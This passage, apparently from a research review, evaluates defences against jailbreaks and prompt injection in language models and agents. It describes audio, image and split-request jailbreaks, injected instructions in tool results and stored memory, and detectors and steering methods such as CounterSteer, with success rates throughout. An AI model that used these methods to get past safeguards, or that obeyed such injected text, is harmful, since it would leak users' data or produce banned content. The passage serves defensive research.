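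Their replacement takes 15 measurements per prompt of how closely the internal states align with the refusal direction, across several layers and token positions, and flags prompts whose combination of measurements is unusual. An attacker now has to weaken refusal while keeping the whole combination normal, and these aims conflict. The best attack that Derya and Sunar could design with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is encouraging, but they tested only attacks derived from GCG. They were also testing their own defence, and JBShield had looked nearly perfect when its developers tested it.

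The value of making attacks harder depends on what the attacker wants. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with ample computing power, and think a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. That is a sound rule for content such as weapon designs, where a single detailed answer may be enough. For abuse that is worthwhile only in bulk, or on a service that suspends accounts after repeated attempts, a tenfold increase in the effort required could stop many people.

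Fourteen minutes of chat takes an attacker little effort, though. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a second language model held out far longer, with one broadly successful attack in the 1,736 hours of testing that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It guards a much narrower range of content than HarmBench covers, and its testers needed an attack that worked across several questions, so the two times aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to suggest that internal signals are more useful as one layer of a system than alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, similarly finds that every type of defence it covers, including circuit breakers, remains somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It recommends testing against persistent attackers with a budget fixed in advance.

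### What incomplete coverage means for added channels

These attacks show that neither circuit breakers nor LAT, as built so far, blocks every harmful state. They all used only text, so they don't show that extra channels weaken a model. A new channel could matter if it reached unblocked harmful states that text does not, but text attacks can't settle whether it does.

If a text attack already succeeds on every request in a benchmark, as Nasr and colleagues' attack on circuit breakers did, adding images can't raise the best success rate on that benchmark. The number of channels then makes no difference, but only because the defence has already failed on every request.

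Under more realistic limits on attackers, a second channel could still make a difference. Li, Han and colleagues' testers failed on 48.3% of requests to the circuit-breaker model within their time limit, and an image or a recording might have helped with some of those. The better a defence stops text attacks, the more another channel could raise the success rate. A developer who reduces the success rate of text attacks to 7% therefore has more reason to test images and audio separately than one whose model still fails every time.

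## What an added channel gives an attacker when the defence is incomplete

If a defence leaves some harmful states unblocked, another input channel can help an attacker in three ways. It may reach unblocked states that text doesn't, in which case the defence has to cover more states. It may reach the same states with less effort, which matters most where a developer is counting on attackers to give up. Limits on repeated attempts can help there. Or it may combine with text so that neither part looks harmful on its own, which defeats any check that reads one channel at a time.

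Most of the experiments relevant to these effects tested attacks on models with no internal defence, so they are better evidence of what a channel can do for an attacker than of what it would add against circuit breakers or latent adversarial training.

### Changes of sound that leave the words alone

Speech may let an attacker do things that typed text can't, because a recording has properties that text lacks, such as pitch and background noise. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests played as audio. Requests in plain synthetic speech succeeded 7.1% of the time.

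The acoustic attack used 20 recordings of each request with different languages, accents, emotions, ages, genders and speeds, and counted as a success if any recording worked. This raised the success rate to 45.8%. The signal attack kept the English words and the speaker but edited the sound, for example by changing the pitch or adding an echo. The best of 20 such edits succeeded 22.3% of the time. A comparison test used one recording of each request, reworded as a role-play.

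| Model | Plain speech | Role-play | Signal attack | Acoustic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 45.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 62% | 55% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 19% | 86% | 40% | 66% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat 8B | 0% | 37% | 3% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 0% | 45% | 1% | 24% |

The rise from 7.1% to 45.8% compares one attempt with the best of 20. If each recording had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 46% of the time, so a typical altered recording need not be any more dangerous than the plain one. Playing the plain recording 20 times would probably not have helped, because the models always chose the most probable next token and so should give the same answer each time. The attacker therefore needs varied recordings, even if no particular voice is especially effective.

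The acoustic attack changed the language as well as the sound. About 86% of its recordings were in languages other than English, and an attacker could also change the language by typing a translation. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of nine audio models, finds that spoken English typically has the lowest jailbreak rate, so language probably explains part of the 45.8%. The signal attack is better evidence about the effect of sound because its edits left the words largely recognisable. In a sample of the edited recordings, a speech recogniser got only 1.9% of the words wrong on average.

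These results count against the idea of a shared representation. If a model's internal state depended only on what a request means, changing the pitch could not change the answer. But the representation could still be shared on average. Suppose a model refuses whenever its state is above 0 on some scale, and the meaning of a harmful request puts it at 1. Each edit to the sound shifts the state by between −1.2 and 1.2. The shifts average zero, so typed and spoken requests have the same average position. But an attacker who tries 20 edits needs only one that lowers the state by at least 1 to avoid a refusal.

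How much sound matters depends heavily on the model. The signal attack almost never worked on Qwen3-Omni but role-play often did, while the reverse was true for Audio Flamingo 3. This fits the earlier finding that speech and text representations overlap in Qwen2.5-Omni, the predecessor of Qwen3-Omni, but not in Audio Flamingo 3. Perhaps an attacker gains little from sound alone when the two channels share a representation, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

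Other tests suggest that a single change of voice usually has a modest effect. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often audio models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them when a male voice read them and 41.8% when a female voice read the same words. Gemini 2.5's refusal rate varied by less than three points between happy, neutral and fearful speech. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) cites research in which a model's middle layers progressively suppress the information about tone that its early layers encode, which would favour a defence placed in the middle layers or later. However, *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that vocal delivery alone can raise attack success notably above text and acoustic baselines, though less so on Qwen2.5-Omni.

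None of this proves that speech reaches harmful states that text can't. Text can also be varied without changing its meaning. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeatedly scrambled letters and changed capitals at random until a model gave a harmful answer, and this succeeded on at least half the requests for every model they tried. Feng and colleagues didn't test typed requests for comparison, so their recordings may have worked only on requests that would also have succeeded with 20 typed variations.

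### Why continuous inputs are cheaper to optimise

An attacker with a model's weights can use gradients to improve an adversarial image by changing each pixel slightly, but a word can only be replaced with another word. A 20-word attack drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a million possible single-word changes, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which of them would help.

Suppose an attack works best when some input number is 0.3, but the available words can only set it to 0 or 1. An attack through a continuous input can set it to 0.3, while a text attack has to use 0 and compensate by changing other parts of the input. This is one reason image attacks on Chameleon needed less computation than text attacks.

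Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control continuous inputs give. The attack adds freely chosen vectors to the embeddings at the start of a prompt, to force the model to produce an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that an attacker can force half the time is roughly

t_max = κ · f · a / n.

Here a is the number of input tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, f is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker can change, and n is the number of different prompts the same change must work on at once, each with its own target. The multiplier κ is a constant that Fort measured for each model.

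For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, κ is about 128. An attacker who controls a quarter of the numbers in the vectors at eight tokens, and has one prompt to attack, can force about 128 × 0.25 × 8 = 256 output tokens. If the same change has to work on two prompts, the attacker can force about 128 tokens on each. Doubling the number of vectors the attacker controls doubles the number of output tokens they can force.

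Fort also compared changing vectors with changing tokens on Pythia-70M. Controlling one input token's vector fixed about 24 output tokens, whereas an attacker who could only swap tokens had to replace about eight to fix a single output token. A vector was therefore roughly 200 times as powerful as a token, apparently because it can carry more information. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each has 8,192 bits, while a choice from about 50,000 tokens has fewer than 16. Tokens gave more control per bit, so continuous inputs help attackers because there is much more to adjust. Fort concludes that turning text into tokens is a powerful defence, which is partly lost when a model takes in images as vectors.

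The relation shouldn't be used to predict what an attacker can do with an uploaded picture. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, the attacks could make changes of any size, and an image encoder doesn't let an attacker set each vector freely. The attacks had to force exact random tokens, which is stricter than getting a harmful answer that can be worded in many ways, but none of the models was trained to resist. More continuous input probably still gives an attacker more control.

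An attacker without the weights loses much of this advantage. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that patterns optimised on one open model tend to overfit to it and fail on others. Their method constrains the patterns and aims for a general meaning instead of exact words, and its images transfer much better. The poor transfer of earlier image attacks may therefore not protect commercial models for long.

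The number of attempts matters to an attacker who can only submit inputs. Hughes and colleagues used the same 159 requests in each channel, so their results can be roughly compared at an equal number of attempts. With up to 7,200 variations per request, text attacks succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o, and images of written requests succeeded on 56%. Image attacks consistently did worse than text attacks on the same model. But on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same limit, speech attacks succeeded on 59% of requests, ten points more than text attacks.

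Of these experiments, that result comes closest to showing that an added channel raises the best success rate. It concerns one simple attack, and a cleverer text attack might have closed the gap. The number of attempts is also an incomplete measure of effort. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the acoustic attack succeeded more often than the role-play (45.8% against 37.6%) but took more computing time per request (about 75 seconds against 12).

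### Splitting a request between text and images

In *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well splitting a request works against models that edit pictures. They presented each of 766 harmful edits in three ways: entirely in typed text, entirely as an instruction marked on the picture, and split, with the text identifying only what to change and a second picture conveying the change in symbols. The table shows how often each model produced a valid, high-risk edit.

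| Model | All in text | All in the image | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 16.0% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.1% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 43.2% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 50.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

Most of the gain came from moving the request out of the text. Splitting the request added seven to ten points on two models and less than one point on the other two.

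In a further test on 100 of the edits, Ye and colleagues examined how the parts work together. They varied separately whether the request was split and whether the picture used written words or symbols, and gave every version to GPT Image 2.

| Version | Not refused | Valid high-risk edit |
|---|---|---|
| All in the image, written words | 42% | 27% |
| All in the image, symbols | 61% | 8% |
| Split, written words | 47% | 29% |
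| Split, symbols | 57% | 54% |

Symbols got past the refusals more often than words did, but symbols alone rarely made the instruction clear enough for the model to follow. Adding harmless-looking text to identify the target made it clear without triggering many more refusals. Splitting the instruction between picture and text therefore raised the rate of high-risk edits by 46 points when the picture used symbols, but by two when it used words. The increase comes from combining symbols with text, since neither change helps the attacker much alone.

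Splitting a request also defeats some filters almost completely. One filter extracted any writing from the images and checked it together with the typed instruction. It rejected 78.2% of the requests written on the picture but only 4.1% of the split ones. A defence that worked out the complete edit before judging it rejected 93.1% of the split requests, but it accepted only 11% of harmless ones. With a looser standard, it accepted 60% of the harmless requests and rejected 66.8% of the harmful ones.

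In principle, internal defences should have an advantage against requests split across inputs. To carry out such a request, the model has to combine the parts, so the complete harmful intention must be represented somewhere inside it even though no single input contains it. Ye and colleagues tested only filters and a defence that makes the model reason about the request, so it is unclear whether circuit breakers or a probe would catch the combined intention. Their models also produce pictures, whereas most research on internal defences concerns text answers.

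An image can also help an openly harmful request get past a model's defences by making it look legitimate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in *MMJailBench* on harmful requests with different pictures attached. The success rate was 34.8% with no image, 37.0% with a blank one and 47.7% with a picture of an authorisation document. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) similarly reports that, for the same harmful instruction, adding an unrelated harmless image raises the success rate little on most models, while adding an image made for an attack raises it a great deal.

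So the content of an image seems to matter much more than its presence. Blank images had a large effect on LLaVA-1.5, but that is an older model, and newer models may have a smaller modality offset. A typed claim of authorisation might also work as well as a picture of one. In *MMJailBench*, the wording of the request had a much larger effect than the picture, with a gap of more than 40 points between the most and least successful styles of wording.

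### Whether text already reaches the same weaknesses

Added channels may be largely redundant. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, offer a simple model of why. They treat a language model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Each example of harmful behaviour in the prompt adds evidence for the harmful mode, whether it comes as text or as an image:

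log-odds of harmful mode = starting value + sum of the evidence.

Suppose the starting log-odds are −4 and each example adds 1. Three written examples bring the total to −1, or a probability of 27%. A fourth example brings it to 0, or 50%, whether it is written or includes an image. In this model, an image helps only if the attacker has no room for more written examples or if further ones would repeat earlier ones.

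On split requests, two changes that achieved little separately achieved a lot together, so their effects didn't simply add up. Simple addition may well describe many ordinary jailbreaks, though. When Wang and colleagues gave models the same instructions as typed text and as pictures of text, the typed versions succeeded 50.7% of the time and the pictures 40.6%. Misreading explains only a little of this gap, which was still more than eight points after they excluded instructions that a model had misunderstood. On GPT-4o, text already succeeded on 87% of requests, so images could add at most 13 points.

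A high success rate in a new channel may also reflect how little safety training the channel has had. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) encoded harmful requests in a cipher made of visual symbols. The cipher succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. They attribute the gap to text-based safety training that doesn't automatically carry over to images. If they are right, safety training on images should shrink the gap.

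Feng and colleagues found that a much simpler remedy, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, reduced some weaknesses in audio. It cut the signal attack's success rate from 22.3% to 2.2% and the acoustic attack's from 45.8% to 9.8%. The models could evidently recognise many of these requests as harmful. But they also refused 46.1% of harmless requests, up from 17.1%, so part of the improvement came from refusing more requests in general.

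Even if lack of training explains the whole gap, that only partly helps the case for internal defences, because their appeal was that developers would not have to train each channel separately. If the gap closes only after training on images, an added channel need not make the final system less safe, but developers have to do more training, and the system is exposed until they do.

### A fair test on one defended model

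Hughes and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and succeeded on 52% of requests after up to 10,000 variations. That model accepts only text, so the result doesn't show what another channel would add. A proper test would compare two attackers on one defended model that accepts both text and images. One attacker would use only text, and the other could use text, images or both. Both would have the same requests, judge and total budget. Researchers should record which requests succeed as well as how many.

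The budget then has to vary. Suppose the test uses 100 requests, and the results come out in one of these two ways:

| Attempts per request | Text and images | Text only, if images just save effort | Text only, if images reach further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 57 | 43 |

Adding images may only reduce the number of attempts an attack needs, or it may let the attacker reach states that text doesn't. The two cases look identical at 1,000 attempts, but at 10,000 the success rate of text attacks catches up only in the first case. Researchers would need to run the larger test instead of extrapolating from the smaller one. Hughes and colleagues could predict success at 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 points, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow the clean power law such forecasts assume.

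Both attackers should have the same computing time as well as the same number of attempts, because an optimised image may count as a single upload but take hundreds of steps to prepare.

To check whether attacks succeed because they combine channels, researchers could take the requests that succeeded only with both channels and try each one again, once entirely in text and once entirely in an image. If both versions fail with the same attack budget, the combination is probably responsible. To find out how much of the attacker's advantage comes from missing safety training, they could retrain the defence on the same harmful requests in both formats and repeat the whole test with new attacks.

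A text attack that stalls at 43 requests doesn't prove that text can't go further, since the search may have been poor. A stricter check would start from an image that works, record the internal states it produces, and use the model's weights to search for text that produces nearly the same states. If such text exists and also gets the harmful answer, the image did not reach anything that text couldn't.

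## Tool outputs and memory: when harm depends on who gave the instruction

The argument for internal defences assumes that what counts as harmful is the same for every channel. That is true of weapon designs, but often not of an agent's actions. Whether sending an email or deleting a file is harmful can depend on whether the user or an attacker asked for it.

### One instruction from two sources

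Suppose an assistant can read web pages and send email. On Monday its user types "forward this file to this address", and the assistant should do it. On Tuesday the user asks for a summary of a web page that contains the same sentence. If the assistant obeys the page, it makes the same tool call as on Monday, but this time it sends the user's file to a stranger.

Anyone training circuit breakers on this example would have to put the tool call in either the harmful set or the retain set. In the harmful set, it would teach the model to break down when users want to forward files, while in the retain set it would help preserve the behaviour that the attacker exploits. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their claims to content that a model should never produce, and few emails fit that description. Their function-call tests stayed within this limit because the users themselves requested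 harmful actions.

An internal defence might still work, because a model's state depends on everything it has read as well as on the words it is writing. Let h(c, s) be the internal state that content c produces when it comes from source s. A defence that acts only on internal states can stop Tuesday's email and allow Monday's only if

h(forward the file, web page) ≠ h(forward the file, user).

The difference also has to be consistent, or the defence will miss the next web page.

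A defence against jailbreaks, by contrast, works best when typed and pictured versions of a weapon request produce the same state, which is why D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average offset of images. Suppose a model represents the instruction to forward a file as (5, 0) when it comes from the user and as (5, 4) when it comes from a tool. Subtracting the offset of tool results, (0, 4), would make the two states identical, so nothing that read them afterwards could distinguish the user's instruction from the tool's. Developers would have to ignore the source when checking for weapon designs and use it when checking for unauthorised actions. A defence that treats all channels alike can't do both, but developers can if the model represents the content of a request and its source in separate directions.

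### How well internal states record the source

The software around a model uses tags to mark system messages, user messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers and tool results, so the model receives a label for each source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how the model represents these roles internally by wrapping the same passages of ordinary web text in each role's tags and training probes to recognise the role from the model's internal states. Because the words were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

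They then applied the probes to injected text and found that the model represented it as the role it imitated, whatever its real tag. Gupta and Tembey (2026) give some of the figures in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* In 1,000 sampled trials, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the injected text as least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when it scored the text as most like one. In 626 other attempts, the attacker imitated the model's own reasoning, and the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the measured resemblance increased.

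So internal states do encode a source, but only the one the text appears to have. An attacker can't change the tag on a web page but can choose the style of its text, so the internal signal is much easier to forge than the tag.

The signal's importance also varies between models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports a similar measurement on two open models. In gpt-oss-20b, successful injections looked more like user text than failed ones at all 12 layers examined. But 96% of injections in that model still looked less like user text than the genuine data beside them, so an injection can work without passing for a user's message. In Qwen3-30B, resemblance to user text did not predict success.

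### Detectors of injected instructions

Gupta and Tembey compared five ways of detecting injections from internal signals, on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models. They reported results separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it ignored. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing would give 0.5.

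| Detector | What it reads | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, ignored | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | State at the last token of the prompt | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-lens | Concepts the model is ready to put into words | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that a tool result contained an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | How much the text resembles a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
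| Attention Tracker | Attention to the user's instruction | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield, which learns to tell injected prompts from clean ones, did best on the attacks that did no harm. On Gemma 4 it also had the best overall score, 0.94 against 0.71 for Attention Tracker, so a developer comparing only overall scores would have chosen a detector that was worse at spotting successful attacks. A likely reason is that a model often ignores text it has registered as an attack. Attention Tracker measures something closer to the harm, because attention to the user's request falls when the model starts working on someone else's request.

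Registering an attack doesn't always protect the model, though. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in 634 turns. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still failed to defend itself.

These comparisons have limits. Gupta and Tembey adapted all five methods to one prompt format with a clear boundary between the task and the external content, which may be easier to handle than what a real agent reads. Attackers had strengthened some of the attacks against the models but never saw the detectors' scores. Gupta and Tembey also cite a case in which length, position or surface appearance could explain a probe's high score, even if the probe did not recognise malicious meaning.

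A related group of detectors looks for task drift, in which a model abandons its user's task for one it found in external data. One of them, TaskTracker, uses linear probes, and Russinovich describes its accuracy as nearly perfect even on data unlike its training examples. This is good evidence that probes can detect drift, but weaker evidence of security, because adaptive attacks usually got past the separate detection models that Nasr and colleagues tested.

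### CounterSteer

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tried to change the model's response to injected instructions instead of detecting them. The resulting defence, CounterSteer, works like this:

1. Record the internal states at the injected text in episodes where the model follows the instruction, and in matching episodes where it doesn't. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction.
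2. Check that subtracting the direction makes the model follow fewer injections and that adding it makes the model follow more. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding it raised the rate from 13.5% to 55.8%.
3. From then on, subtract a fixed amount of the direction from every token of every tool result, at three layers, while the model reads its input.

The change to each state h is

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖,

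where d is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is how much states usually vary along it, and α sets the strength. For example, take h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3. Subtraction gives (0, 4), and the rest of the formula stretches this to (0, 5) so that the state keeps its original length of 5.

The second step was necessary because a direction can indicate how the model will respond without giving any control over the response. One candidate direction separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%.

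The table shows results on 180 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. The last column gives the number of ordinary tasks the model completed with the defence, as a percentage of the number it completed without the defence.

| Model | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
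| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Some text filters let fewer attacks through than CounterSteer but disrupted more ordinary tasks. In a separate comparison on gpt-oss-20b, 1.1% of attacks succeeded with a filter called PIGuard and 9.1% with CounterSteer, but PIGuard preserved only 58.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90.6% for CounterSteer.

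Adaptive attacks did better than these fixed ones. AutoDojo, which rewrites each injection up to six times against the defended agent, succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence. When Russinovich gave an attacker the exact direction and strength in use, a gradient-based search succeeded in two of 52 episodes. Replaying 2,018 texts that had worked in a public red-teaming contest produced 128 successes in 2,052 episodes without the defence and none with it, but those texts predate CounterSteer and nobody had adapted them to it.

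That record against adaptive attack is better than most internal defences have. But Russinovich, who developed the defence, also ran the tests, and acknowledges that they used replayed attacks and automated search, with at most six rounds of rewriting and no people attacking the live system. CounterSteer also makes models worse at reasoning about retrieved text. When Russinovich put test questions inside a tool result, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and compliance with formatting instructions fell by 15.2 points, while school mathematics was unaffected.

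CounterSteer relies on the surrounding software to mark which tokens belong to tool results. It doesn't infer where text came from using the model's internal states, so it doesn't act on text that a user pastes into the chat from a malicious page. Developers could extend the method to any channel the software can tag, but they would have to tag each new one, and Russinovich has not tested such an extension.

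### Attacks that CounterSteer doesn't stop

In a tool hijack, the injection makes the agent call a tool that the user never asked for, as in Tuesday's email. CounterSteer nearly eliminates tool hijacks. It does less against parameter manipulation, in which the agent calls the right tool but uses a detail supplied by the attacker. For example, if the user asks the assistant to forward a file to an accountant, a retrieved page can state that the accountant's address has changed, which need not sound like an order.

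Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each type of attack on 18 development samples for gpt-oss-20b. With the defence, tool hijacks succeeded on three samples and parameter manipulation on 13, counting a sample if any wording worked. Without it, parameter manipulation succeeded on all 18. Only SecAlign, which trains the model itself on injections, resisted the attacks well, failing on only one sample. However, its training had included the same families of wording, and the related MetaSecAlign failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search.

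To find out why, Russinovich trained probes to predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. Probes on the injected text scored an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. Probes on the point where the model wrote the hijacked detail scored between 0.82 and 0.90. Between those two points, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then accepted it, a median of about 1,300 characters into its output. By then the attacker's claim was part of the model's own text. Steering the model while it wrote didn't help. Four of 65 attacks succeeded with steering, compared with five without it.

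The problem is harder still when the user tells the agent to act on whatever a document says. If the document is a bill, a false line on it is simply data, and an agent that pays it has done what the user asked. Nine of the user tasks in the AgentDojo tests, covering 36 of the 180 cases, delegate authority in this way. All the attacks that still succeeded against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b were of this kind. Russinovich also found that the internal signature of following an injection was weaker or absent when the user had delegated authority. A defence must therefore sometimes identify both the source of an instruction and what the user has authorised that source to do.

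### Stored memory

Text can lose its source label when an assistant saves it to memory and uses it later. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The user wants copies of all invoices sent to this address", and the assistant saves a note saying so. A week later, the user asks it to deal with an invoice, and the software adds the saved notes to the context. The note is in the assistant's own words, perhaps next to preferences that the user really expressed. The assistant can still follow the instruction even if the page no longer exists.

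If the software inserts the note as a tool result, CounterSteer would weaken any instructions in it, along with the user's real preferences. If the software puts the note in the system message or the user's turn, CounterSteer would not act on it. Role probes have a similar problem, because a note the model wrote may look like the model's own text, whatever led the model to write it.

Russinovich's closest test to memory used relay attacks, which pass an injection through text that the model writes. Across turns of a conversation, none of 18 attempts worked even without CounterSteer, so the test could not show whether the defence helps, and Russinovich treats the question as open. CounterSteer did reduce how often the model completed the first step, repeating the injected text, from seven of 24 attempts to none. This could help with memory too, since a model that doesn't repeat an instruction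 is less likely to save it. But 24 attempts are few, and a note can preserve the substance of an instruction without quoting it.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) deal with part of the same problem outside the model in *CausalArmor*. They observe that an injected goal can spread across turns through memory and repeated tool calls. When their system finds an injection, it therefore also replaces the agent's subsequent reasoning with a placeholder, so the agent has to plan again from the user's request. This removes the attacker's influence from the current context, but a note the agent had already saved elsewhere would survive unless the software deleted it too.

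A more general remedy is to store each note with a list of everything the model had read before writing it, and to distrust the note if anything on the list was untrusted. This is safe but strict, because an assistant that opened one web page would have to distrust every note it wrote for the rest of the session, including accurate records of what its user said. Developers could reduce this loss by having a separate process write notes from the user's messages alone. Both remedies need the software to record where each note came from, because by the second session the model's internal representation of the note may no longer show its source.

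### Injection rates in coding, computer use and browsing

If internal defences made all channels equally safe, injections should succeed about equally often wherever an agent works. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' capabilities and safety, includes figures that allow a rough check. It covers agents that write code, agents that operate a computer through its graphical screen, and agents that browse the web through screenshots or page text. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on and no injection-specific safeguards.

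| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

The rates differ widely, but the tests differ too much to attribute this to the channels. The coding and computer-use attackers were automated systems that had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The browser attacks came from tests on an older model and had 10 attempts per scenario. Attacker strength also affected the rate more than the surface did. For Sonnet 5, moving from coding to computer use raised the rate about sevenfold, while using a stronger attacker on the same coding scenarios raised it about 65-fold.

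Even the ranking of the surfaces depends on the attacks used. In the table, Fable 5.1 looks much weaker in coding than in computer use. But on a fixed set of attacks from public competitions, with up to 15 attempts each, the attack success rate was higher for computer use (4.1%) than for coding (0.3%) or other tool use (0.0%).

Fable 5.1's coding figures also mix two models. When a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's software passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the stronger coding attacker's successes came on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. Those requests may have contained attacks that were easier to resist, since the classifier had let them through.

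Anthropic also tested probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts. Their benefit varied with both the model and the type of task. For Opus 5 without extended thinking, they cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by 80% (from 84.94% to 17.00%) but the computer-use rate by only 8% (from 3.57% to 3.29%). For Sonnet 5 without extended thinking, the cuts were 7% in coding and 79% in computer use. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could account for much of this variation. Still, a developer who relied on the coding results alone would have badly misjudged the probes' effect on computer use.

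An earlier card gives slightly more support to the idea of shared protection. In it, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. A common internal mechanism would produce that pattern, but so would training on each separately.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a robustness of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against those hidden in external content. Taken literally, these figures mean that indirect injections succeeded 287 times as often (2.87% against 0.01%). The two kinds of attack may not have been equally strong, but one would expect a gap in this direction if models have difficulty identifying who wrote an instruction.

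### Tracking sources outside the model

Some defences use ordinary software to track sources. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) describes them in terms of a plan for how the agent will do a task and a policy for what it may do. On Tuesday the plan would be to read the page and summarise it. If the agent then tried to send an email, the software could block the call without having to recognise the web page's text as an attack.

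A policy can list forbidden actions or depend on where data came from. CaMeL, one of the strictest of these systems, makes its plan from the user's request alone and never revises it. One of its example policies allows a calendar event only if every invitee is trusted. Other systems label data as public, internal or confidential and block transfers from a higher level to a lower one. ROPE, as Russinovich describes it, accepts a value for a protected detail, such as a recipient's address, only if it comes from the user or from a source the user named. That would stop the false address that CounterSteer often misses. Russinovich suggests combining ROPE and CounterSteer but has not tested this.

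In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their own defence, the Sanitizer, is a second language model that removes suspicious instructions from every tool result.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
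| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's zero comes from its design, which prevents text in a tool result from adding a step to the plan, while the Sanitizer's depends on a language model recognising each injection. The Sanitizer looks better than CaMeL here, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves warn that the attacks in these benchmarks are weak. They also took CaMeL's figures from its developers because they couldn't fully reproduce them.

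CaMeL's fixed plan fails if a file is missing or a tool has changed. AgentDojo probably understates this problem, since according to Xiang and colleagues only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. They think agents need to be able to change both, but text from outside can then influence the changes. They point out that systems which let a language model revise the policy after reading raw tool output are open to adaptive attacks. They would let a model make such decisions only from short, structured information, and would ask the user in ambiguous cases. A fixed plan also doesn't protect against a false line on a bill that the user has asked the agent to pay.

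CausalArmor uses a looser kind of tracking. Before a risky action Y, such as sending a message, it measures the influence of each part X of the context C as

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

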